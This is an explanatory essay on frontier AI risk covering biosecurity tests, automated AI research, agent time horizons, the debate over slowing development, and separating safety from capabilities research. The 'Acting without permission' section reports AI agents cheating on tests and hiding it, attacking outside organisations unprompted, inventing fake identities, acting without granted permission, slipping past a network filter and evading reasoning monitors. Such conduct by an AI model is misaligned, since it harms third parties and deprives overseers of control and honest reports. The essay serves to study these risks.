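Models have improved since mid-2025, but perhaps not by much in this area. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found it "highly capable", but saw mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump. Thezvi notes that Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for OpenAI's High level and slightly better on those for Critical. He doubts it deserves a Critical rating but isn't confident, partly because a model might deliberately do badly on tests.

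The most important finding in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) was that an early version of the model, tested with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the fault would have mattered most if someone had found a way past the filters.

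Developers are also running short of useful test questions, since the models already beat experts on many of the old ones. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes two newer tests. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and had the model predict whether each experiment would support its hypothesis. Another firm had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. These tests are closer to real research, but neither can show whether a person with the model's instructions could make a dangerous virus in a real laboratory.

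A randomised trial with the models of late 2026 could show more, but nobody seems to have published one. Until someone does, the CB-1 rating depends largely on written tests and expert judgement.

### Doing AI research

An AI system that does AI research harms nobody directly, but it could bring about every other dangerous ability sooner. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when it helps each researcher roughly as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI set a higher threshold, Critical, for much larger effects, such as fully automated AI research.

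According to OpenAI, none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High. GPT-6.2 Astra did, and it is the first model at that level that the company has released to the public. Before letting more of its staff use Astra for programming, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour and built a central system, called Control Room, that can watch and stop its tasks.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to estimate how much of each task Claude had led, so the figure could be too high or too low.

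Even if the 26% figure is correct, it doesn't mean that research is going much faster. If Claude's share of the work used to take 26% of everyone's time and now takes none, the other 74% still has to be done, so research would go at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. But Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which suggests that people's decisions, computing power or something else still limits it.

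Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be overly critical when somebody else answers their question. Still, the agents seemed much better at running experiments than at producing research that experts would accept.

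This may be a smaller obstacle to faster AI development than it sounds. A lab can make a lot of progress by having a few good researchers choose the questions and thousands of agents run the experiments, so the rapid advances that Pachocki worries could come as early as 2027 wouldn't require a model that could do his job.

### Acting without permission

A model that causes trouble by itself has to carry out long tasks without help. METR measures how long with time horizons, using tasks that it has timed skilled people doing. It fits a curve in which a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

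chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b measures how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. AISI analyzed METR's data and estimated that the horizon doubles about every four months.

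METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers any value above that unreliable. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks long enough that the model often fails them. If the model succeeds at nearly every task, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 100 hours.

AISI has the same problem with its shorter cyber tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI says success rates without its token limit are so high that it can't calculate a horizon.

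A long time horizon doesn't show that a model can sustain itself in the real world without human help. METR mostly uses software tasks with clear goals, and the horizon measures how long those tasks take people, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can run unsupervised for 16 hours. AISI has also tested skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, and found them improving quickly. These tests measure what a model is able to do, but the danger also depends on whether it tends to do it.

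Plenty of evidence shows that models break rules without being told to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when AISI asked.

Newer models behave better on some tests but not on others. OpenAI set up a fake target inside a difficult hacking task to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the fake target in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

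AISI got the opposite ranking when it tested the two models in a different simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra had completed an attack nobody requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. It attacked the supply chain, the people and software that other software depends on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that in independent tests Astra invented fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without it.

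These results are consistent with each other. OpenAI had trained Astra especially hard to respect security restrictions, and that training may have worked better in situations similar to those it covered. In addition, AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so a more skilful model could score higher without being more likely to attempt one. Either way, one good result in a company's own test is not enough to show that a model will behave safely.

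Agents have also attacked real targets. The attack on Hugging Face that worried Amodei took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. It took OpenAI until 20 July to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

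At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. One of the models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

AISI also had an incident, involving 122 test runs, in which some agents acted against people and organisations outside the test. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) says that both Anthropic and OpenAI models were responsible. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that it resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access and setting up live monitoring. Meanwhile, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training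 had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

In these incidents the models had the ability, the tendency and the access together. Most of the incidents happened during hacking tests, some of them run by safety testers, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would do such a thing. The agents' aims also seem to have been narrow, and a long way from a plan to take over the world. METR thought that the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from trying to understand how the test was scored, so even a narrow aim can lead to a real attack.

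To resist people, a model would also need to avoid notice. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. According to thezvi, monitors that also see a model's actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects reading a model's reasoning to become much less useful soon.

### Are current systems still far from dangerous?

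An attacker with an unrestricted copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could probably break into some real companies' networks today. Few attackers have such a copy, though that is unlikely to stay true through 2027. A good security team might catch those who do.

Unauthorised action is also a danger on a small scale, because agents have already attacked outsiders without being told to. The larger fear is of a system that people can't shut down. The incidents don't show that any model can resist people who know what it is doing and are trying to stop it, but OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack, which is a reason for some caution.

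The old claim that AI systems are far from dangerous abilities is closest to being right for AI research, since people still choose the questions and no lab has reported fully automated research. But the gap may close quickly, so "far" is a doubtful description. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow eightfold in a year. Models that can do a two-day project now could do a three-week one by the end of 2027.

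The claim may still be true of a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. But the strongest evidence for it comes from models more than a year old, and Anthropic's rating of Claude Opus 5.5 is a good reason not to rely on the claim. Repeating Hong's trial with current models and several times as many people would help settle the question.

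## Would slowing AI development make it safer?

Slowing AI development would probably make it safer if the leading developers slowed down together and spent much of the extra time on safety. One company stopping for a few weeks would change little. If one company or country stopped for a long time, less careful rivals could take the lead, though that would probably take longer than many people assume.

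The argument for slowing AI development is that safety problems take time to solve, so if dangerous systems arrive later, people will have solved more of those problems by then. Governments, which move slowly, would also have more time to write laws and reach agreements.

### What would people do with more time?

Amodei thinks a slower pace would let companies put more into alignment, testing, running their operations well, and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. Some of this work takes months. AISI, for example, spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.4-fold in five, so a test can become too easy before it's finished.

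A short slowdown does the most good if developers would otherwise fall slightly short of making AI safe. If alignment turns out to be easy, they won't need the extra time. But the hardest problems might remain unsolved even with more time. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and if he is right, one extra year would achieve little unless it led to more time.

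Grace argued in her essay for AI Impacts that even a couple of years of delay could be worth a huge effort. Each year of delay provides eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to go to AI safety. Relations between countries change, so an agreement that is impossible now may become possible. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did in February 2020 as covid spread, so people who had won one year of delay might then win another.

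But a slowdown also lengthens the period in which something can go wrong. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The group estimates that good regulation could cut that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, it says, that means an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

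If the 1% monthly risk applies to each company separately, three companies running powerful AI for 18 months would face a total risk of about 42%. Over 30 months, the total would be about 60%. To keep it near 40%, each company would have to get its monthly risk below 0.6%. If every month of operating powerful AI is dangerous, slowing helps only when it makes each month a good deal safer. If the danger comes mainly from moving to a more capable model before anyone understands it, the extra months add much less risk. The percentages are guesses, but the distinction matters whatever the numbers are.

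Institutions do seem to need time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) argues more broadly that society's institutions are already fragile and that very rapid change will strain them.

Governments could also waste the time a slowdown gives them. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement and to develop joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability. Doing this work during a slowdown would give officials more options when it ended, but if they hadn't started thinking about it beforehand, much of the time would pass before they produced any results.

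### The race as a game

A slowdown can be unilateral, where one developer or country slows without waiting for others, or coordinated, where rivals slow together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead in AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but if both go ahead, both end up worse off than if both had held back.

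Grace doubts that AI is that kind of game. Her models have two players who each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In what she calls a suicide race, any building destroys everything, which costs each player ten units. She then considers a version in which building leads to destruction half the time and an ordinary arms race the other half. These are the average payoffs:

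| What the players do | No risk of catastrophe | 50% risk | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds | Builder +9, other −10 | Builder −1, other −10 | Builder −11, other −10 |
| Both build | −1 each | −6 each | −11 each |

If there is no risk of catastrophe, each player should build whatever the other does, though both end up worse off than if neither had built. If catastrophe is certain, neither should build, even if the other does. If the risk is 50%, each player should copy the other. Building alone gives −1, compared with 0 if neither builds, but once the other player builds, joining in gives −6, compared with −10 for not building.

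With the same payoffs, the best choice depends on p, the chance of catastrophe. If the other player holds back, building gives 9 − 20p on average and holding back gives 0, so building is better only when p is below 45%. If the other player builds, building gives −1 − 10p on average and holding back gives −10, so building is better only when p is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other.

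In Grace's payoffs, which she made up, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is counted as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone stops being worthwhile once the risk of extinction reaches about 8%, while the upper limit stays at 90%. The median respondent at the 2026 safety leaders' summit put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25%. Someone who believes that figure, and thinks extinction is much worse than losing to a rival, should hold back if the rival does and build if the rival builds.

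Each developer therefore has to trust the other to hold back. This also explains how a race can start when only one side thinks the risk is low. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% will build whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts it at 25% then has a reason to build too. Persuading the first developer that the danger is real would change both decisions.

The game assumes that two builders are no more dangerous than one, but a race could make both careless. It also gives the players only two choices, while a real developer can slow down a little or share its safety research.

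Grace built a more detailed model in which one developer's safety work also helps its rival. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into capabilities. A developer that works only on safety gives up what would otherwise be a 50% chance of building AGI first. In the model, this is still its best choice, because the rival gets half the benefit of the safety work, and a safer win by the rival is better than an even chance of winning unsafely. Grace doesn't think the model is very good, and the answer would change if the rival ignored the research. But it shows that a race doesn't automatically give everyone a reason to speed up.

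### Would less careful developers take the lead?

Many opponents of a slowdown think other countries would keep developing AI and gain ground. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Nora Belrose, a critic of pausing interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, made a fuller argument in *AI pause will likely backfire*, part of the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate on the subject. She predicts that the researchers who care least about safety would move to countries without a pause, or work remotely for labs there. She also expects that some developers in the pausing countries would continue illegally, and that other governments would invest more in AI because they saw a chance to get ahead.

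The objection is strongest when rivals can progress just as quickly without the leader, which Chinese labs probably can't. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese labs couldn't follow American work. The larger figure comes from IFP's estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power. IFP thinks Chinese labs recover about half of the resulting lead through distillation. They also learn from published research and buy training data more cheaply once American labs have finished with it.

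AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. This implies that China would advance at one-third to two-thirds of its usual speed. All these estimates are uncertain, partly because Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, measures the gap using public release dates, and American labs often keep their best models private for months.

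The result could also change as labs get better at protecting their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defences hold, Chinese labs should fall further behind, but they will also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

AI Futures Project makes another argument for a unilateral slowdown. American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign government spies. If they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon after. Using some of their lead to improve security could therefore leave the United States further ahead when it matters most. This works only if companies improve their security during the slowdown.

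### How much does a rival gain from a pause?

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and one pauses while the other continues. If time horizons double every D months and the pause lasts P months, the rival's horizon at the end is 2^(P/D) times as long as the paused developer's. With a doubling time of four months, it is about 1.27 times as long after a six-week (1.4-month) pause and about 2.8 times as long after a six-month pause.

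| Doubling time | After a six-week pause | After a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.38 times | 4.0 times |
| 4 months | 1.27 times | 2.8 times |
| 7 months | 1.15 times | 1.8 times |

A developer that pauses may lose its lead, depending on how far ahead it was. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the median leading model stays in front for about seven weeks, and that open models trail the frontier by about four months. A developer that was seven weeks ahead could pause for six weeks and still lead its rival by one week, with a horizon about 4% longer. Open models would still be more than two and a half months behind. If the developer paused for six months instead, open models would be two months ahead of it, with horizons about 1.4 times as long.

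The seven-week figure is only a rough guide to a company's lead, because the next model to take the lead may come from the same company. A six-week pause would still use up most of a typical model's time in the lead, so even a short pause is a real commercial sacrifice.

These calculations assume that the pausing developer stops improving completely and later resumes at its old speed, while the rival continues at its old speed throughout. Amodei's six-week delay doesn't fit the first assumption because it affects only pre-training, so rivals should gain less from it than the table suggests. A rival that slowed to half speed without the leader to follow would gain only three months from a six-month pause, so if it started six months behind, it would still be three months behind.

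The calculation could also understate how far a pause would set a developer back. If the rival's better model speeds up its own research, the gap will keep growing after the pause ends. But the paused developer could catch up quickly if its researchers had new ideas ready to use. And a rival whose model has a longer time horizon isn't necessarily dangerous, or more likely to reach superintelligence first.

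### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

Compute overhang is computing power that accumulates unused during a pause and could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. Suppose governments ban large training runs for ten years while manufacturers keep improving chips. When the ban ends, companies can train much larger models than anyone has studied.

Belrose illustrates this with the price-performance of AI chips, which doubled about every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after 20. She thinks a sudden jump would be especially dangerous, because people learn to control AI by watching each model misbehave, correcting it and trying again. With gradual progress, they can also use a well-tested model to help align a slightly stronger one.

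At the same rate, chips would improve by only about 3% in six weeks and 15% in six months. The overhang would be larger than these figures because companies would also keep buying chips during the pause. Still, the overhang objection applies mainly to long pauses that end suddenly.

An overhang also has a limit. After a pause, developers with better chips can quickly approach the level they would have reached anyway, but the chips alone don't take them past it. Dangerous systems would therefore probably not arrive earlier than without a pause. The main loss is that researchers miss the models in between, which might have given them useful warnings.

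Governments could make the jump smaller by raising the limit on training gradually. Belrose doubts they would follow a careful schedule, and she points out that progress would still be faster than usual while the limit was rising. A pause on making training chips, such as Fithian and Holliday's, would deal with the cause directly, as would any pause that made companies buy fewer chips because they could no longer train with them.

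If companies can run existing models during a pause, they can keep using their chips to serve customers, but they can also return those chips to training when the pause ends. AI Futures Project warns that companies could also prepare training data in advance and find cheaper ways to run models. It expects more of this "dry tinder" to build up under international agreements than under domestic ones, because international agreements can last much longer. Its own plan for a deal between the United States and China includes "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably so that neither side could break the agreement and race ahead with a stockpile of chips.

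### Does safety research need the newest models?

Researchers can't test a method of controlling a future model on that model until somebody builds it. Belrose thinks the field already went through something like a pause before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers then had no general-purpose AI to study, so they worked on theory and small experiments. In her view, they achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. She expects another pause to have the same effect.

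The history she describes is a good reason not to rely on theory alone, but a pause now would be very different from one in 2023, when she was writing. A pause then would have left researchers with GPT-4, and she found it hard to imagine how that model could be much better aligned. Researchers who paused today would have models that cheat on tests, notice when they are being tested and sometimes attack outsiders, so they would have plenty to work on before they needed a stronger one.

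Belrose also believes that alignment is fairly easy, because of what she calls the white box argument. Developers can see and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts those numbers to improve the model's performance. She argues that if a model were secretly planning murder, training would almost certainly make such planning less likely, because it doesn't help the model earn better feedback.

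But people can read every number in a model without understanding what the numbers do together. Training also responds only to a model's behaviour during training, so the model could learn to behave well there and still misbehave elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra, for example, launched unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation despite being trained to respect security restrictions. This suggests that developers haven't solved the problem yet, though it doesn't show that training can never solve it.

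The need for new models matters more to when developers should slow down than to whether they should. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when the risk per month is highest and the AI systems available can help with safety research. Its staff agree that developers should slow down sharply once AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some of them think slowing down sharply now would also clearly help, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly.

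Waiting for the best moment to slow down is risky too, because the government might change its mind, or people might still be arguing about whether AI had reached the agreed level when it was already well past it. The group therefore wants a moderate slowdown now, partly so that everyone learns how to run a stricter one.

### What would people lose by waiting?

If advanced AI can cure diseases, delaying it will mean that more people die of them. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

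A simple calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce risk to be justified. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. On the generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would save more people than it let die if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. This counts only deaths among people alive today. Including future generations would strengthen the case for delay, while including AI's help against other threats to humanity, such as pandemics, would weaken it.

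Two people who agree completely about the value of medicine can therefore still disagree about slowing down. On these assumptions, someone who thinks the total risk from AI is half a percent should reject the delay, while someone who accepts AI Futures Project's estimate that regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to 40% should easily accept it.

A slowdown at the frontier also wouldn't postpone every benefit. Researchers could keep using existing models, and Grace thinks specialised medical AI could do a lot without anyone building more general systems. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Growth still roughly doubles each year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

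That scenario may reassure people who worry about lost growth, but not people who want a slowdown so that society can adapt. If more than nine in ten Americans had no paid work within ten years, governments would still have a lot to handle.

### Could anyone check a pause, or end it?

An international pause needs some way to detect cheating, because a country that secretly kept training would gain an advantage over everyone who stopped. Scher and colleagues propose tracking AI chips and checking what people use them for. Large training runs need so many chips that they are easier to find than ordinary software projects. But as algorithms improve, training needs fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters.

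Checking American companies would be much easier. AI Futures Project thinks auditors working inside each company could confirm how it divided its computing power, with legal protection for staff who reported cheating. A deal with China would probably need devices attached to the data centres and a search for chips that neither government had declared. The devices take time to develop, so it would be sensible to start before anyone agrees to a pause.

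Other critics fear that a pause would last too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite pause*, written for the same 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI heavily enough to delay its spread by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Belrose thinks that a global authority strong enough to enforce a pause could turn into a permanent tyranny.

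Belrose doubts that anyone can establish an effective global pause, because countries could cheat. If someone did establish one, she thinks it would be harmful, because it might never end and could give too much power to whoever enforces it.

Grace found the fear of a permanent halt hard to understand and expected any delay to be temporary by default. Others pointed out that international treaties usually fail by being too weak, and that none has yet produced a world tyranny. Neither argument is conclusive, because governments have sometimes kept "temporary" restrictions for decades. A pause could expire unless governments voted to renew it, or limit its inspectors' power to large data centres. But with an expiry date, a country that wants to race would know how long it had to wait, and companies could use the time to prepare for a sudden restart.

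Critics also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Belrose says advocates of a pause do, since governments don't normally pause new technologies. A commenter on a repost of Belrose's essay replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, so accepting that AI poses a significant risk already meets much of that burden. This is a fair argument for some action, but it doesn't show that a pause would reduce the risk.

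### Do leading companies want a slowdown for the money?

AI companies might profit from some kinds of slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for slower development, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The software executive Maya Mikhailov said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that companies spend billions on training, but most business customers don't use the newest models. A lab could save money by selling the models it already has. She added that a slowdown might also lead to rules that hurt cheaper open-weight and Chinese competitors.

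Smaller developers worry about this. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which makes open-source AI and estimates that its model is about six months behind the best American ones. He told NPR that whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market after an industry-wide freeze, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Four customers have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress.

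Bellamy is right that freezing everyone where they are would preserve the leading companies' advantage. A limit on only the most capable models would remove that advantage, because smaller developers could keep improving until they reached the limit. A proposal's effect on competition therefore depends on whom it restricts and whether smaller companies could afford to comply.

Leading companies also have strong financial reasons to go faster. They need to justify their valuations, repay debts and release new models before customers leave. A company that would profit from a slowdown could still be right about the danger, and many people who want a slowdown don't own any part of an AI company. The conflict of interest is a better reason to have someone else set the rules than to dismiss the warnings. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to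 letting the industry regulate itself.

The effect on safety also depends on whether a company slows its research or only its public releases. After endorsing Amodei's essay, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release protects people from criminals who would misuse the model, but it would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because the company could still use the model privately to build a stronger one.

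## Can safety research be told apart from capabilities research?

People can often tell safety research from capabilities research, but no single test works in every case. They can sort research by its motive, its topic, or its measured effects on a model's safety and general ability. Measured effects are the best guide, though they leave out what happens later if a method attracts investment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT, is the hardest case because it began as safety research and helped turn chatbots into a business.

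### Purpose and topic

As Ngo pointed out, if research is sorted by purpose, a lab could build the most powerful model yet and call it safety research. Outsiders also can't check motives, and there are rewards for claiming good ones.

Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways this happens. Papers from safety teams and famous safety researchers often get the safety label by default, even if they would pass as ordinary capabilities papers with a little rewording and different authors. Companies want to look responsible, and academics describe their work in terms that appeal to funders. Safetywashing doesn't require lying, since someone can sincerely want safer AI and still write a paper whose main effect is a stronger model.

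Sorting research by topic avoids guessing at researchers' motives, but most safety topics contain both kinds of work. Hendrycks and Mazeika, for example, divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. Capabilities researchers have always tried to improve accuracy, so a paper on "truthfulness" could belong to either field.

The topics of safety research also change. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) observes that researchers have generally counted a model as safe if it refuses harmful requests, but that in recent work a safe answer must also be helpful, for instance by explaining the refusal. Under that definition, making an assistant more helpful is partly safety research.

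Abstract arguments about a topic don't settle much. For example, one can argue that robustness against people who try to trick a model will come with general ability, because a superintelligent system would never fall for simple tricks, or that it won't, because clever people still fall for optical illusions. Both arguments sound reasonable, but when Ren and colleagues measured robustness, whether it came with general ability depended on which tricks they used.

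### Measuring both effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to measure what a method does. Their test has two measurements and a comparison:

1. Measure how much the method improves a safety goal, such as resistance to attacks.
2. Measure how much it changes general ability, using tests that tend to reflect it. Their examples are accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and scores in Atari games.
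3. Credit the method with safety progress only if the balance between the two improves, so that the model is safer than it would have become through the gain in ability alone.

They suggest that cautious researchers go further and look for methods that leave general ability roughly unchanged, because greater intelligence can help or harm safety. If a method also raises general ability a lot, its overall effect on safety is hard to judge, even when its safety score has gone up.

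In an example with invented scores, a safety team makes two new models, B and C, from model A. Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point of general ability usually brings one extra point of safety.

| Invented scores | General ability | Safety | Safety expected at that ability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (the start) | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Model B | 60 | 62 | 50 | +12 |
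| Model C | 75 | 64 | 65 | −1 |

The last column comes from a simple formula, in which S is safety, G is general ability and k is the number of safety points that usually come with each point of ability:

difference = S − [S of model A + k × (G − G of model A)]

Model C has the highest safety score, so a company could truthfully advertise it as the safest of the three. But an ordinary model as capable as C would also have scored 65, so the team's method added nothing. Model B gets credit for all 12 points.

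The result depends on k. If each point of ability usually brought only 0.8 points of safety, model C would be two points ahead of expectations instead of one behind. The team needs results from many ordinary models to estimate k. Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak loosely of a "safety-capabilities ratio", but dividing one score by the other would be a mistake. The ratio makes model C (0.85) look slightly better than model A (0.83), but it means very little because the two tests have unrelated scales.

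Some existing methods can pass this test. Anomaly detection helps people notice when a model receives input unlike its training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve it without much change in accuracy. Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on deliberately misleading images, passes even more clearly, because it makes image classifiers harder to fool but slightly worse at ordinary images. It also costs more, so most companies don't use it for image classification, and a method that easily passes the test can therefore do little good in practice.

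Many safety researchers already measure general ability, but they do so to check that their methods have not made models less useful. *SEDATE* (2026), for example, presents a safety method that intervenes on a chosen set of neurons, and tests seven models on reading comprehension, school mathematics, summarising and two other skills. The same results could reveal a capabilities externality, but a researcher worried only about losses may well welcome a gain.

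### Researchers who assess themselves

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a checklist of 15 questions for safety papers. Six concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than general ability, and name a way it could speed up capabilities or bring a catastrophe closer. They also tick boxes if the work advances ordinary capabilities tasks, helps with general goals such as planning or efficiency, involves a skill that correlates with intelligence or education in people, or improves safety only by improving capabilities.

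Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the checklist to their own paper, *Representation Engineering*, in an appendix. Their method looks for concepts such as honesty in a model's internal activity. They give the model a task that requires honesty and a matching task that doesn't, record the activity during both, and find a pattern that distinguishes the two. They can then use the pattern to detect lying, or adjust the activity to make the model more honest.

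In the appendix, they argue that this does not improve general capabilities "in any broad way", because the underlying model stays fixed and they only nudge its behaviour. They warn that people may worry less about deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Developers or countries might then race harder to develop AI. This is a sensible worry about a risk that no benchmark would have detected.

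In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported a record score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch models repeating common misconceptions. Their method raised the model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points. A year later, *Safetywashing*, which has several of the same authors, reported that TruthfulQA scores mostly rise with general capability. The 2023 gain didn't come from a bigger model, so it could reflect greater honesty. But answering more questions correctly is useful for almost any task, and the score alone doesn't separate gains in honesty from gains in accuracy.

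The checklist relies heavily on researchers' judgement of their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled it in for *Jiminy Cricket*, their earlier project that used text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, they had made text generation more efficient in a popular software library. They write that this "contributes to general capabilities research", but they left the box about general goals unticked because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. They may be right, but another researcher could have ticked the box.

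Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, applied the same checklist to a philosophical framework about the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world. They concluded that the framework promotes safety more than it hinders it, but they had no model to test and could support this only by argument. The checklist can make researchers think about side effects, but it gives outsiders little evidence that those effects are small.

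### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

The test also needs a good measure of safety. Ren and colleagues examined common safety benchmarks to see how many mostly measure general capability.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most:

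capabilities score = w₁ × (result on benchmark 1) + … + w₁₂ × (result on benchmark 12)

This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, while a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56.

Next, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. This compares the order in which two tests rank the models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, without ties:

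Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and safety ranks 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. Two models' ranks differ by one, so the sum of the squared differences is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Ren and colleagues would write this as 90%. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

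The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capabilities is hard to distinguish from a capability test. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low.

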